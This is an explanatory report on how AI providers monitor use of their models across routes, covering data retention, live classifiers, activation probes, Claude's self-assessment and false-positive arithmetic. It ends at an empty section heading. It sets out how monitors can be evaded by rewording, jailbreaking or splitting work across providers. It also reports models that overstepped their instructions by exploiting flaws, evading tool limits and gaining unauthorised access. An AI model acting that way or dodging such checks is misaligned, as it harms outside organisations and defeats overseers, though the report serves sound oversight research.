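# How AI providers monitor usage across their own apps, APIs, cloud platforms and third-party clients

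## Access routes and what each party can see

The companies that develop AI models and set the rules for their use, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, monitor how people and programs use those models. They do this partly for billing, debugging and product research. They also do it for safety, looking for people who use models for fraud, hacking or weapons work, and for models that go beyond their instructions, for example by deleting files that nobody asked them to touch.

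How much an AI provider can observe depends on the access route, the path a request and its answer take between the user and the model. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI knows the account and keeps the conversation. When a bank employee asks Claude, Anthropic's model, the same question through Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic receives none of the text, because Amazon runs the model and holds any record of the exchange. Other arrangements fall between these two, such as when a provider processes the text without storing it, or keeps a complete transcript without knowing who wrote it.

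These differences became more important commercially on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company began that day to require that prompts and outputs be stored for 30 days for its "covered models", the ones it considers capable enough to need special rules. The requirement applies on every platform that offers these models. Customers whose contracts had promised that nobody would store their text generally had to accept storage or do without the models.

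### Six routes to a model

A first-party app is one that the provider makes itself, such as ChatGPT, the Claude apps, or Claude Code, a tool Claude uses to write and run code on a programmer's machine. The user signs in with a provider account, and the provider runs the model and stores the conversation so that the user can return to it. The provider also wrote the software on the user's device, which can send the provider data about its own operation. On business plans, the employer can see usage too. Anthropic's Compliance API lets organisations retrieve activity records and transcripts, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives six years as the default storage period in that API for transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines.

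Customers use the direct API (application programming interface) through their own program instead of the provider's app. The program sends text with a secret key and gets text back. The key identifies an organisation, which may be one hobbyist or a company with a million users of its own.

Many businesses reach models through a cloud company instead. What each party can see then depends on who operates the software, and the product names are misleading about this. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one version of Claude that Anthropic operates and another that AWS operates. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the first, in which Anthropic runs the model and handles prompts and outputs, while AWS handles sign-in and billing. The second is on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs everything. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies the provider's software into accounts that only the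 Bedrock team controls, so model providers have no access to logs, prompts or answers. Google Cloud also offers Claude in an "Anthropic managed" and a "Google managed" version.

On Microsoft Foundry, the third large platform, Anthropic operates the Claude service even when a customer chooses the deployment labelled "Hosted on Azure", Microsoft's cloud. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, this is true of both hosting options. With the Azure option, Anthropic processes prompts and keeps any stored text on Azure, but sends safety scores, identifiers and usage data to its own systems outside Azure. Microsoft monitors the use of models it sells directly, using its own systems and personnel to analyse prompts and outputs for harmful content and patterns of abuse.

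Other firms build products on an API, such as customer-service bots, legal research tools and coding assistants. Webber describes the usual flow in *Who holds the keys?*. The prompt travels from the customer's systems to the developer's platform, which forwards it to the provider under the developer's own key, and the answer returns the same way. Some customers insist on using their own key. The provider's contract is then with the customer, but the traffic still passes through the developer. Intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which passes requests from many developers to many models, can add another hop.

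Finally, a person who subscribes to a first-party app may prefer to use the model through a third-party client, which is software made by someone else. The client attaches the subscriber's login credentials to each request, and the provider counts the traffic against the subscriber's personal plan. Anthropic reserves that login for its own applications. Its *Legal and compliance* tells outside developers to use API keys and forbids them to route requests through users' subscriptions. Enforcement of this rule has caused a dispute.

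### What data there is and what companies do with it

Content means the prompts sent to the model, including any files, screenshots or command results that the software attaches, and the outputs it returns. Metadata describes a request without reproducing it, and includes the account, time, volume of text and network address. Client telemetry is what an app reports about its own use beyond the request, such as crashes or whether a programmer accepted a proposed edit. The results of automated checks are best treated separately, because a provider can keep a score such as "likely misuse, high severity" after deleting the text that produced it.

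The line between content and metadata is not always obvious. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content, but it includes the schemas that customers write to set the format of structured outputs. Anthropic caches such schemas for up to 24 hours, even for customers with a no-storage agreement, and warns healthcare customers to keep patient details out of them.

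An app can send telemetry to its maker even when another company hosts the model. When a programmer runs Claude Code, Anthropic's software, with a model on Bedrock, the text goes to AWS. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends usage metrics and error reports to Anthropic and its error-logging contractor by default when it uses Anthropic's own API, but not when it uses a cloud platform. A firm that hosts Claude Code for others can turn the metrics back on. On every route, Claude Code sends a site's hostname to Anthropic to check against a blocklist before fetching a web page. When a company connects Anthropic's desktop app to a cloud platform's model, the app sends conversations only to that platform, but it still sends crash reports and product analytics to Anthropic unless an administrator disables them, according to Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress*.

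People often conflate four things a company can do with content. It must process the content for a model to answer a prompt. It may store the content afterwards, and "retention" is how long the company keeps it. It may allow human review, in which an employee reads stored text, usually after an automated flag. It may also train future models on the text.

A provider can store content without training on it or letting people read it. OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless a customer opts in, but by default it keeps API prompts and answers for up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse. It also offers approved customers an option that stores encrypted content but bars people from reading it unless the law requires them to. Anthropic's June policy for covered models allows limited human review. No employee can open retained conversations by default, but a small group of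 approved reviewers can do so in cases such as an automated flag, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records every access.

Zero data retention (ZDR) limits only what a provider stores. Under ZDR, Anthropic still processes prompts and responses and runs safety checks, but it normally does not store the text after returning the answer. It keeps the classifier results, which are scores from programs that sort text by risk, to enforce its usage policy. If those programs flag a session, it may also keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that look like child sexual abuse material for manual review, regardless of the customer's agreement. Some features, such as batch jobs that run for hours, require storage, and Anthropic's ZDR agreements do not cover data used with them. Providers also still have a ZDR customer's account information and traffic volumes.

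European data protection law distinguishes the data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the data processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a business builds on an API, the business is usually the controller and the API provider is its processor. In a consumer app, the provider is usually the controller.

Anthropic names itself as the data processor on its own API, Claude Platform on AWS, the Anthropic-managed Google service and Foundry. It names the cloud company as the processor on Bedrock and the Google-managed service. Companies sometimes label the same service differently. For Claude Platform on AWS, AWS lists both firms as data processors, while Anthropic's comparison identifies the processor only for the text the model handles and lists Anthropic alone. The two descriptions are compatible because AWS processes the identity and billing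 data.

### How long the consumer apps keep conversations

As of December 2026, ChatGPT and Claude both keep saved chats until the user deletes them. A deleted ChatGPT chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Exceptions apply to chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account, and to those it must keep for security or legal reasons. Files the user saved to the app's library remain after the chat is deleted. Temporary chats do not appear in the history and are not used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

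The legal exception applied in 2025, when a court in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats that users had deleted. OpenAI says this obligation ended on 26 September 2025.

Claude's consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) have the same 30-day limit after deletion. In 2025, *Anthropic Privacy Update* reported a new setting that makes a larger difference. Users who let Anthropic train on their chats also allow it to keep the data, without identifying details, for up to five years. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, this applies only to chats that the user starts or resumes after switching the setting on. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data from consumer plans for either 30 days or five years, depending on the same setting. When automated systems flag a conversation as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to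 two years and the risk scores for up to seven.

These rules also make consumer traffic the easiest usage for a provider to study. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic analyzed Claude conversations for outside partners, including METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The conversations came only from Free, Pro and Max users, not from Team, Enterprise or API customers. Studies of AI use based on such samples leave out most of the routes that businesses use.

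### One request on each route

An administrator checking her own server and an intruder looking for a way into someone else's could use exactly the same words to tell a coding agent to scan for weaknesses.

A coding agent works in a loop. Its software sends the model the user's instruction, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns a command, which might start a port scanner, a program that tests which services on a machine accept connections. The software runs the command, usually on the user's computer, and sends the output back to the model in the next request. The model's operator can therefore see the instruction, the command and, if the loop continues, the scan results. It cannot see the scan's network traffic, which passes between the user's computer and the server being scanned.

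In Claude Code on a personal plan, Anthropic can connect all of this text with the subscriber's account and receives usage metrics from the software. Claude Code also saves session transcripts on the user's computer, in readable form, for 30 days by default. Anthropic sees more if the user starts the session in the web version, because the agent then runs on a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. All outbound traffic goes through a proxy for audit logging and abuse prevention, so the connections to the target server cross Anthropic's equipment.

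If the user instead writes a script against the direct API, Anthropic gets the same text under an organisation's key, but no telemetry. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* promises automatic deletion within 30 days, while the newer developer documentation says conversation content is not retained by default, except for covered models. Both can be true if 30 days is the maximum for most models and a fixed term for covered ones. The handling is the same on Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's information about the customer comes from a sign-up form with the organisation's name, type, country and intended use, and from the owner's email address.

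On Bedrock, prompts and outputs go to AWS but not to Anthropic. AWS does not store them for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5.2, a covered model, AWS's *Data retention* states that if the customer has chosen a setting that permits it, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, with review by its own staff, and does not share them with Anthropic. The one thing Anthropic might still learn is the server's hostname, which Claude Code sends to it for the blocklist check if the agent opens the server's website with the built-in fetching tool. A port scan from the command line does not use that tool, so it would not trigger the check.

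When the agent is a start-up's product, the provider's customer is the start-up, which knows who the user is. Both companies receive the text. When someone uses a subscription through a third-party client, the provider can identify the subscriber because the login is personal. However, the client's maker decides what the software logs and whether to tell the provider about crashes, rejected edits or commands that the user stopped.

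The table compares these outcomes for Claude when no special agreement applies. Anthropic can keep flagged content longer on the routes it runs.

| Route | Who receives the content | Who knows the end user | Who stores what | Who can suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-party app (Claude Code, personal plan) | Anthropic | Anthropic, through the account | Anthropic: sessions for 30 days, or five years with training allowed. User's computer: transcripts for 30 days | Anthropic |
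| Direct API | Anthropic | The customer; Anthropic knows the organisation | Anthropic: content for at most 30 days (the full 30 for covered models) | Anthropic |
| Provider-run cloud platform (Claude Platform on AWS) | Anthropic | The customer; Anthropic and AWS know the organisation | Anthropic: as on the direct API. AWS: identity and billing data | Anthropic; AWS through sign-in and billing |
| Cloud company's own platform (Bedrock) | AWS | The customer; AWS knows the account holder | AWS: up to 30 days for Claude Fable models, nothing for Claude Opus 4.8 | AWS |
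| Another firm's product on the API | The firm and Anthropic | The firm; Anthropic only if the firm passes on details | The firm: under its own terms. Anthropic: as on the direct API | The firm, for one user; Anthropic, for the firm |
| Third-party client on a personal subscription | Anthropic, and the client's maker if traffic crosses its servers | Anthropic, through the subscription | Anthropic: under its consumer terms. The client: whatever its maker chose | Anthropic |

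According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, if AWS's systems detect a possible violation, it emails the address on the customer's account to ask about the use. AWS may then cut off access to a model or the whole Bedrock service if the customer breaks the terms or fails to reply. In the scanning example, the email would go to whoever manages the company's cloud account, who may not know about the scan.

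The customer can also watch its own traffic, often in more detail than the provider does. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains how an organisation can export Claude Code's usage, costs and tool activity to its own systems. The desktop app on a cloud platform can also copy prompts, answers and tool outputs to the customer's own collector, and Anthropic receives none of them. An employer with these exports could match the scan to an employee and a ticket number in minutes. The exports are optional, however, and the desktop app's export leaves out message content by default.

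### Full text from an unknown user

The API leaves the largest gap of these routes between how much of a request the provider can read and how much it can know about where the request came from. The provider may have the full text of the scanning request and still be unable to tell whether it came from a security firm's employee, an anonymous visitor to a free website, or an automated job that no person started.

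Providers have tried to narrow the gap by asking their customers to label each end user. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, a safety identifier, which is a string that stays the same for each end user. *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the username or email address, which turns it into a code that does not reveal the original, or using a session number for visitors without an account. The identifier lets OpenAI connect several requests to one person without learning that person's name.

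Customers have a reason to supply identifiers, because they let OpenAI block a single end user, whereas without them the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. OpenAI names only suspicious biology and chemistry activity as current grounds for blocking an identifier, so the server scan might not lead to a block. It also asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which it cannot do itself. The same problem arises when requests pass through intermediaries. OpenRouter warns its customers that requests without a user label share a single identity at the provider, so one person's violation can affect everyone behind the account.

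Anthropic's counterpart is the user profile, a record that a platform can attach to its requests. The profile can represent an end user or a company to which the platform resells Claude, and it has fields for details such as country, account status and a hashed email address. The platform supplies these details and Anthropic does not verify them, so a dishonest or careless platform could enter false information. Anthropic also provides links that send the end customer to a verification portal. This is a stronger measure, but it depends on the platform being willing to make its customers go through verification.

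Even if a provider knows who the user is, it may not know what happens to the model's answer. Anthropic classes its tool for running shell commands as client-side, meaning the model proposes a command and the customer's software runs it in the customer's environment. That software might show the command to an engineer for approval, discard it, or run it against ten thousand addresses. Anthropic learns what happened only if the software sends the result back in a later request. Developers can also split the work between companies, using one provider's model to write a scan and another's to interpret the findings, so that neither provider sees the whole exchange.

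## How traffic is checked for misuse and model misbehaviour

Software does most of the checking, some of it while the model is answering and some hours or months later. A provider's employees read very little of the traffic, even where the provider receives all of it. When the software flags a conversation, a person may read it, and the provider may then warn the customer, restrict the account or close it.

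Providers check traffic for both misuse and model misbehaviour. In misuse, a person wants help with something harmful, such as breaking into a stranger's server. In model misbehaviour, the user makes a legitimate request but an agent goes further than the instructions allow, for example by scanning a neighbouring company's network along with the user's own. Most published methods and numbers concern misuse.

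### From request to enforcement

Each step needs different data, so a decision not to store content damages some steps and leaves others intact.

| Step | Data it needs | What happens if nobody stores content |
|---|---|---|
| Check while the model answers | The current conversation, in memory | Works as before |
| Automated check afterwards | Stored conversations | Only checks that run before deletion remain |
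| Grouping by customer or across accounts | Account details, plus flags or summaries | Flags still add up; nobody can compare unflagged text |
| Human review | The flagged text and its context | Reviewers have only a score and category, unless an exception lets the provider keep flagged text |
| Warning, block or ban | The account's identity and some evidence | Still possible, but harder to justify or appeal |

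Anthropic checks traffic live with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as versions of Claude that the company has either given written instructions or trained for the task. Several run at once, each checking for one kind of harm. If a classifier detects an apparent attempt to write spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt to make the reply safer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply. On its own apps, Anthropic also checks uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material by comparing short codes computed from the files.

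A live check can also pass the request to a weaker model. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's covered models, has safeguards for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that when the cybersecurity or biology safeguard is triggered, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic originally gave worse answers to people it suspected of building competing models, without telling them. It dropped the secrecy after protests, which led to more false alarms. False alarms were already a complaint about Fable 5, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported in June that Anthropic was working to reduce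 them.

A provider that stores text can later run checks it had not thought of when the text arrived. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's live biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges there. Because Anthropic had kept the exchanges, it could check them afterwards with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197. After Anthropic excluded those from its own teams and from authorised attempts to break the safeguards, 62 remained. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

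Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider mainly loses the ability to go back to conversations that looked harmless at the time.

Grouping often needs less text, because a list of flags with a time, category and account for each is enough to show that one customer triggered forty in a day. Content or summaries are necessary when an attacker spreads the work over many requests that each look innocent. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of a system that looks for this pattern while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. To connect several accounts to one operation, investigators also need something the accounts have in common. Anthropic looks for unusual spikes in activity and compares its data with outside reports on known attackers.

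Human reviewers handle the cases that software cannot settle. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older page, describes thresholds that trigger some actions automatically, while reviewers decide edge cases and audit the classifiers. Reviewers need to read the conversation because a score of "likely intrusion, high severity" could equally describe an intruder or an administrator checking her own server, and something the user wrote twenty messages earlier may show which it is. Companies disagree about whether the provider's staff or the customer's should do this reading.

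The penalties range from a warning to permanent loss of access. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a third-party summary of the company's rules, also lists temporary suspension and throttling, which limits how much a customer can use the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers serious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. Besides closing accounts, Anthropic adjusted its safeguards after each one and, where appropriate, passed information to authorities and other companies. Such case studies depend on content, because another company could learn very little about how an attack worked from a list of scores.

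### Probes that read a model's activations

Running a second language model over every exchange takes a lot of computation. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise harmful material from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the main model has already computed.

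Anthropic uses a probe to decide which exchanges get a check that needs more computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for blocking harmful answers. In the production version, a simple probe checks every exchange and sends any it flags to a heavier combination of a probe and a separate classifier. Human testers found the fewest serious ways around this version per thousand attempts, and it used the least computing power. In its first week, it refused real users' requests at a rate the researchers considered acceptable.

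Reflection AI, which develops a model called Beam, published more detailed results for cybersecurity in November 2026. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 adjustable numbers, compared with Beam's 501 billion. The probe gives a harm score at every token and keeps a memory of the earlier conversation. It was trained on traces, which are complete records of agent sessions. A language model divided the traces into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless by working through a series of questions about the company's cyber policy.

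The researchers tested the probe on 6,282 further traces and compared it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read each chunk as text and rated its harmfulness from 0 to 100. They set each system's threshold to flag at most 5% of the benign traces in a separate validation set. The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks, and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. The probe flagged 5.44% of the benign test traces, slightly over the 5% target.

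The size of this advantage depends on how the provider uses the flags. The two systems were nearly level at flagging whole sessions: the probe caught 94.1% of harmful traces and the text monitor, Kimi K3, caught 92.6%. For a nightly search for suspicious accounts, the text monitor would therefore have been almost as useful, though more expensive. The probe was better at locating the harm within a session, which matters for interrupting an agent before it runs a command, but it also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% against 7.2%). At a stricter setting, which allowed flags on only 1% of benign validation traces, both systems missed much more, but the probe caught 65.0% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 27.7%.

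The labels may have favoured the probe, because it was trained on labels from the same judge that labelled the test data, whereas Kimi K3 had a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. Alfano and colleagues also left out chunks that the judge could not label clearly, which a human reviewer would probably find difficult too.

Their other tests better indicate how the probe might behave in use. It raised a false alarm in 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, far below its rate on the harder benign traces. Kimi K3, scoring whole sessions, raised one in 0.03%. The team also replayed successful attacks that an automated attacker had made on Beam. If an attack counts as blocked when the probe flags it by the end of the response, the attacker's success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to learn how to avoid it.

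Timing is a harder problem for live blocking. Of 2,828 harmful traces, 795 received their first alert only after the first harmful chunk, and 168 received none. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced Beam's output modestly, by 4.8% when it shared a processor with the model and by 0.6% when it ran on its own.

A probe reads numbers that exist only inside the running model, so it needs no stored text, but the company running the model has to operate the probe. API customers cannot attach one, and a developer whose model runs entirely in another firm's cloud can do so only if that firm cooperates.

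### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic also uses the model that had the conversation to judge it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has run since June 2026. After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

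The check takes little extra computation because the conversation is still in the model's working memory, whereas a separate classifier would have to read it from the beginning. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, puts the extra computation at less than 2% and says separate safety models can take up nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

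The researchers compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier, another language model working from detailed instructions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations the stronger classifier had flagged and 94% of those the classifier had marked as high priority. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier. They do not show how many conversations both missed or how often human reviewers would have agreed.

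More capable models caught far more violations. In a comparison of four model sizes that 凤凰网 describes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. When researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the method still detected those categories almost as well.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), an older benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It compared commercial safety filters with general models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 detected about 87% of harmful prompts, whether plainly worded or disguised, with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. LLM Guard, a specialised filter, recognised some known tricks for disguising a request but caught at most 3.3% of plainly worded harmful prompts in any category of harm. The models are now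 old and the test used only single messages, but the results suggest that a check needs to understand a request about as well as the model answering it.

*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that a user who has persuaded Claude to help may also have persuaded it not to report the conversation. A small external filter is worse at interpreting conversations, but the user has not tried the same trick on it. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answered prompts that they classified as harmful when asked separately, in up to 30% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half for Mistral Large. A model that complies with a request may therefore still be able to classify it as harmful, but self-assessment takes place inside the same conversation, where the user's framing is still present.

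Its results in live blocking support O'Shei's worry. According to 凤凰网, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers who see a refusal can keep rewording the request until it gets through. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, without showing its assessments to users or adding them to the rest of the conversation. Every night the system groups the flags by organisation and refers organisations with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team.

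This method found misuse that other checks had missed. Anthropic traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single API customer and reported them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it also uncovered a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. The method can find large-scale abuse, but a customer who makes one dangerous request a month would not stand out in a nightly count.

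Self-assessment requires storing only the result, not the conversation. However, if the result includes a sentence explaining why the conversation looked harmful, that sentence may reveal part of what the user wrote, even after the provider deletes the conversation.

### Why most flags are wrong

A 1% false-positive rate sounds low, but harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, so there are 1,000 harmful ones. A check that catches 78% of them produces

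1,000 × 0.78 = 780 true flags.

The other 9,999,000 conversations are harmless. If the check wrongly flags 1% of them, it produces

9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990 false flags.

The provider now has 100,770 flags, of which 780, or about one in 129, are correct. If reviewers spent two minutes on each flag, they would need nearly 3,400 hours, and they would still miss the 220 harmful conversations that were not flagged. Blocking every flagged account would be worse, since almost everyone affected would be innocent.

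The volume and the share of harmful conversations are invented for the example, and the result is sensitive to that share. If 1 in 100 conversations were harmful, about 44% of the flags would be right. This is one reason the same check can work well on suspicious accounts and badly on the whole user base. At the original share, the check would need to flag fewer than 1 in 12,000 harmless conversations for even half of its flags to be right.

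Providers therefore want a second check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check had the same accuracy and made independent mistakes, about 608 true and 1,000 false flags would remain, and reviewers could read all of them in a few days. In practice the mistakes are not independent. For example, a probe, a language model and a human reviewer might all flag a security company's legitimate scan for the same reason. So the second check needs information that the first did not have, such as the rest of the session or the customer's line of business.

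Grouping flags by customer also helps. If false alarms fell at random, a harmless customer with 100 conversations a day would have about a 1 in 300 chance of getting five or more flags in a day, while a customer with ten harmful conversations would usually get seven or eight. Again, real results are less favourable, because false alarms are concentrated among customers who do security, medical or biological research. 凤凰网 describes one remedy, in which an administrator gives the self-assessment a list of systems the customer may legitimately test. Claude then lets that work pass but still flags attacks on anything else.

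A second check needs access to the text. In a live system the text is still in memory, so a heavier classifier can read it before the user sees an answer. An overnight check or a human reviewer the next morning needs a stored copy. A provider could keep only the flagged conversations, but in the example this would mean storing about 100,000 conversations from innocent users to find 780 harmful ones.

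### Summaries in place of conversations

Analysts also want to find kinds of misuse that no classifier yet covers, which they cannot do by reading conversations at random. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that used Claude to summarise conversations and group similar ones. Analysts could then read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations and notice, for instance, that many accounts were producing the same kind of spam.

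Clio is an early version of Anthropic's current monitoring. By August 2025 the company was describing an "insights tool" that sorts conversations into broad topics, which it used to measure how people use Claude and to decide where new safeguards were needed. Because topic descriptions do not identify offenders, Anthropic added hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then examines the summaries together for problems with an account. Anthropic applies it to possible hacking and to computer use, where Claude operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

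Anthropic uses click farms, which generate fake views or clicks, as an example of misuse that looks harmless in any single click but harmful in a summary of a thousand. The monitoring model looks for a list of known harms and also has instructions to report obviously harmful use outside that list. Staff can then read the few original conversations behind a worrying summary.

Summaries reduce how much people read, but software must still process every conversation to write them. The summaries can also contain sensitive facts, and Anthropic applies the same access rules to them as to the original text. Since June 2026, self-assessment has also given the company a short record of each conversation, produced as the conversation happens.

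### When the agent oversteps

Checks for misuse can miss an agent that exceeds its instructions, or can lead the provider to suspect the user instead. If an administrator asks for a scan of one server and the agent attacks another, a cyber classifier may flag the attack without showing that the administrator never asked for it. If the provider then closed the administrator's account, it would punish the wrong party and leave the model unchanged.

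Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of overstepping. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and the company notified each one.

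To find such cases, a monitor has to compare the standing instructions and the user's request with the agent's commands and their results. Self-assessment has some of this context, and 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment has recorded agents taking actions that users had not authorised. But a model that can hide an action from the user could also leave it out of the assessment. Reflection AI's probe scores the user's requests and the model's actions separately, so in principle it could spot a harmless request followed by a harmful action. However, Alfano and colleagues tested it only on misuse by users and leave open whether it would catch a model trying to avoid detection.

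Stored transcripts have revealed serious cases of model misbehaviour. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three incidents found in that search, in each of which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. No live safeguard could have stopped them because Anthropic had deliberately switched off Claude's cyber safeguards for the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic responded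 with measures including better containment and monitoring, and research into how such behaviour arises in training.

Anthropic also monitors its own employees' use of Claude for model misbehaviour. The *Risk Report* (2026) lists automated checks on past sessions, classifiers that can block an action, reviews of proposed code changes, and isolated environments (sandboxes) that limit what an agent can reach. Anthropic considers a misaligned model less likely to cause a catastrophe when used by customers than when used inside the company.

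Outside the company, the customer controls many of the most useful protections. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that some developers make agents ask for confirmation before they carry out a plan, which catches overstepping before any monitor has to. On an API, the customer's software runs the commands, so the customer decides whether the agent has to ask first. The report also describes monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and warns that training a model against such a monitor can teach it to hide its intentions while behaving just as badly.

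## The case for the provider keeping 30 days of records

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day the company released the first two models under the rule, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied on every platform, even to customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, and Anthropic said it would extend the rule to later models of similar or greater capability.

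Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to anyone, with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved partners, at first a small group of companies that defend networks or run important infrastructure.

### The reasoning

Anthropic's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Models at this level make serious harm easier.
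2. Some attacks look harmless in any single request.
3. Those attacks show up only when someone compares requests made at different times, which means storing them.
4. Therefore nobody can release such a model safely without storing its traffic for a while.

In its launch post, Anthropic supported the claim about harm mainly with evidence from cybersecurity. The models it calls "Mythos-class" are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and they can carry out other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving between machines. The evidence on biology was more tentative. Without special training, the models did better than software built for protein research at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. Anthropic warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, but noted that shell assembly is the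 simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block harmful requests as they arrive, but Anthropic says it probably cannot stop every jailbreak, or trick for getting past a model's safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic therefore aims to make the remaining jailbreaks take so much time and so many resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. To do that, it needs some record of what people have tried.

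The policy page gives examples of attacks spread over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. Espionage and data extortion involve many separate steps, and Anthropic says its classifiers can recognise such campaigns only by looking across requests. OpenAI agrees on the need to look across requests, although it designed a system that avoids giving its staff the text of those requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another.

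A thief who steals a company's API key can use it against the company's own systems, staff or clients, and each request then appears to come from a trusted account. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time. Banks and hospitals will probably find this the most persuasive reason for retention, because they can see it as protection and not just surveillance.

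There is little public evidence about the covered models. The misuse cases that Anthropic (2026) published for December 2025 to August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, apart from one distillation case. Fable 5 was on sale for less than three of those nine months, so the absence of cases means little. Anthropic describes the rule as a conservative approach, and it is best understood as a precaution against harm that had not yet appeared.

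### How much storage the argument supports

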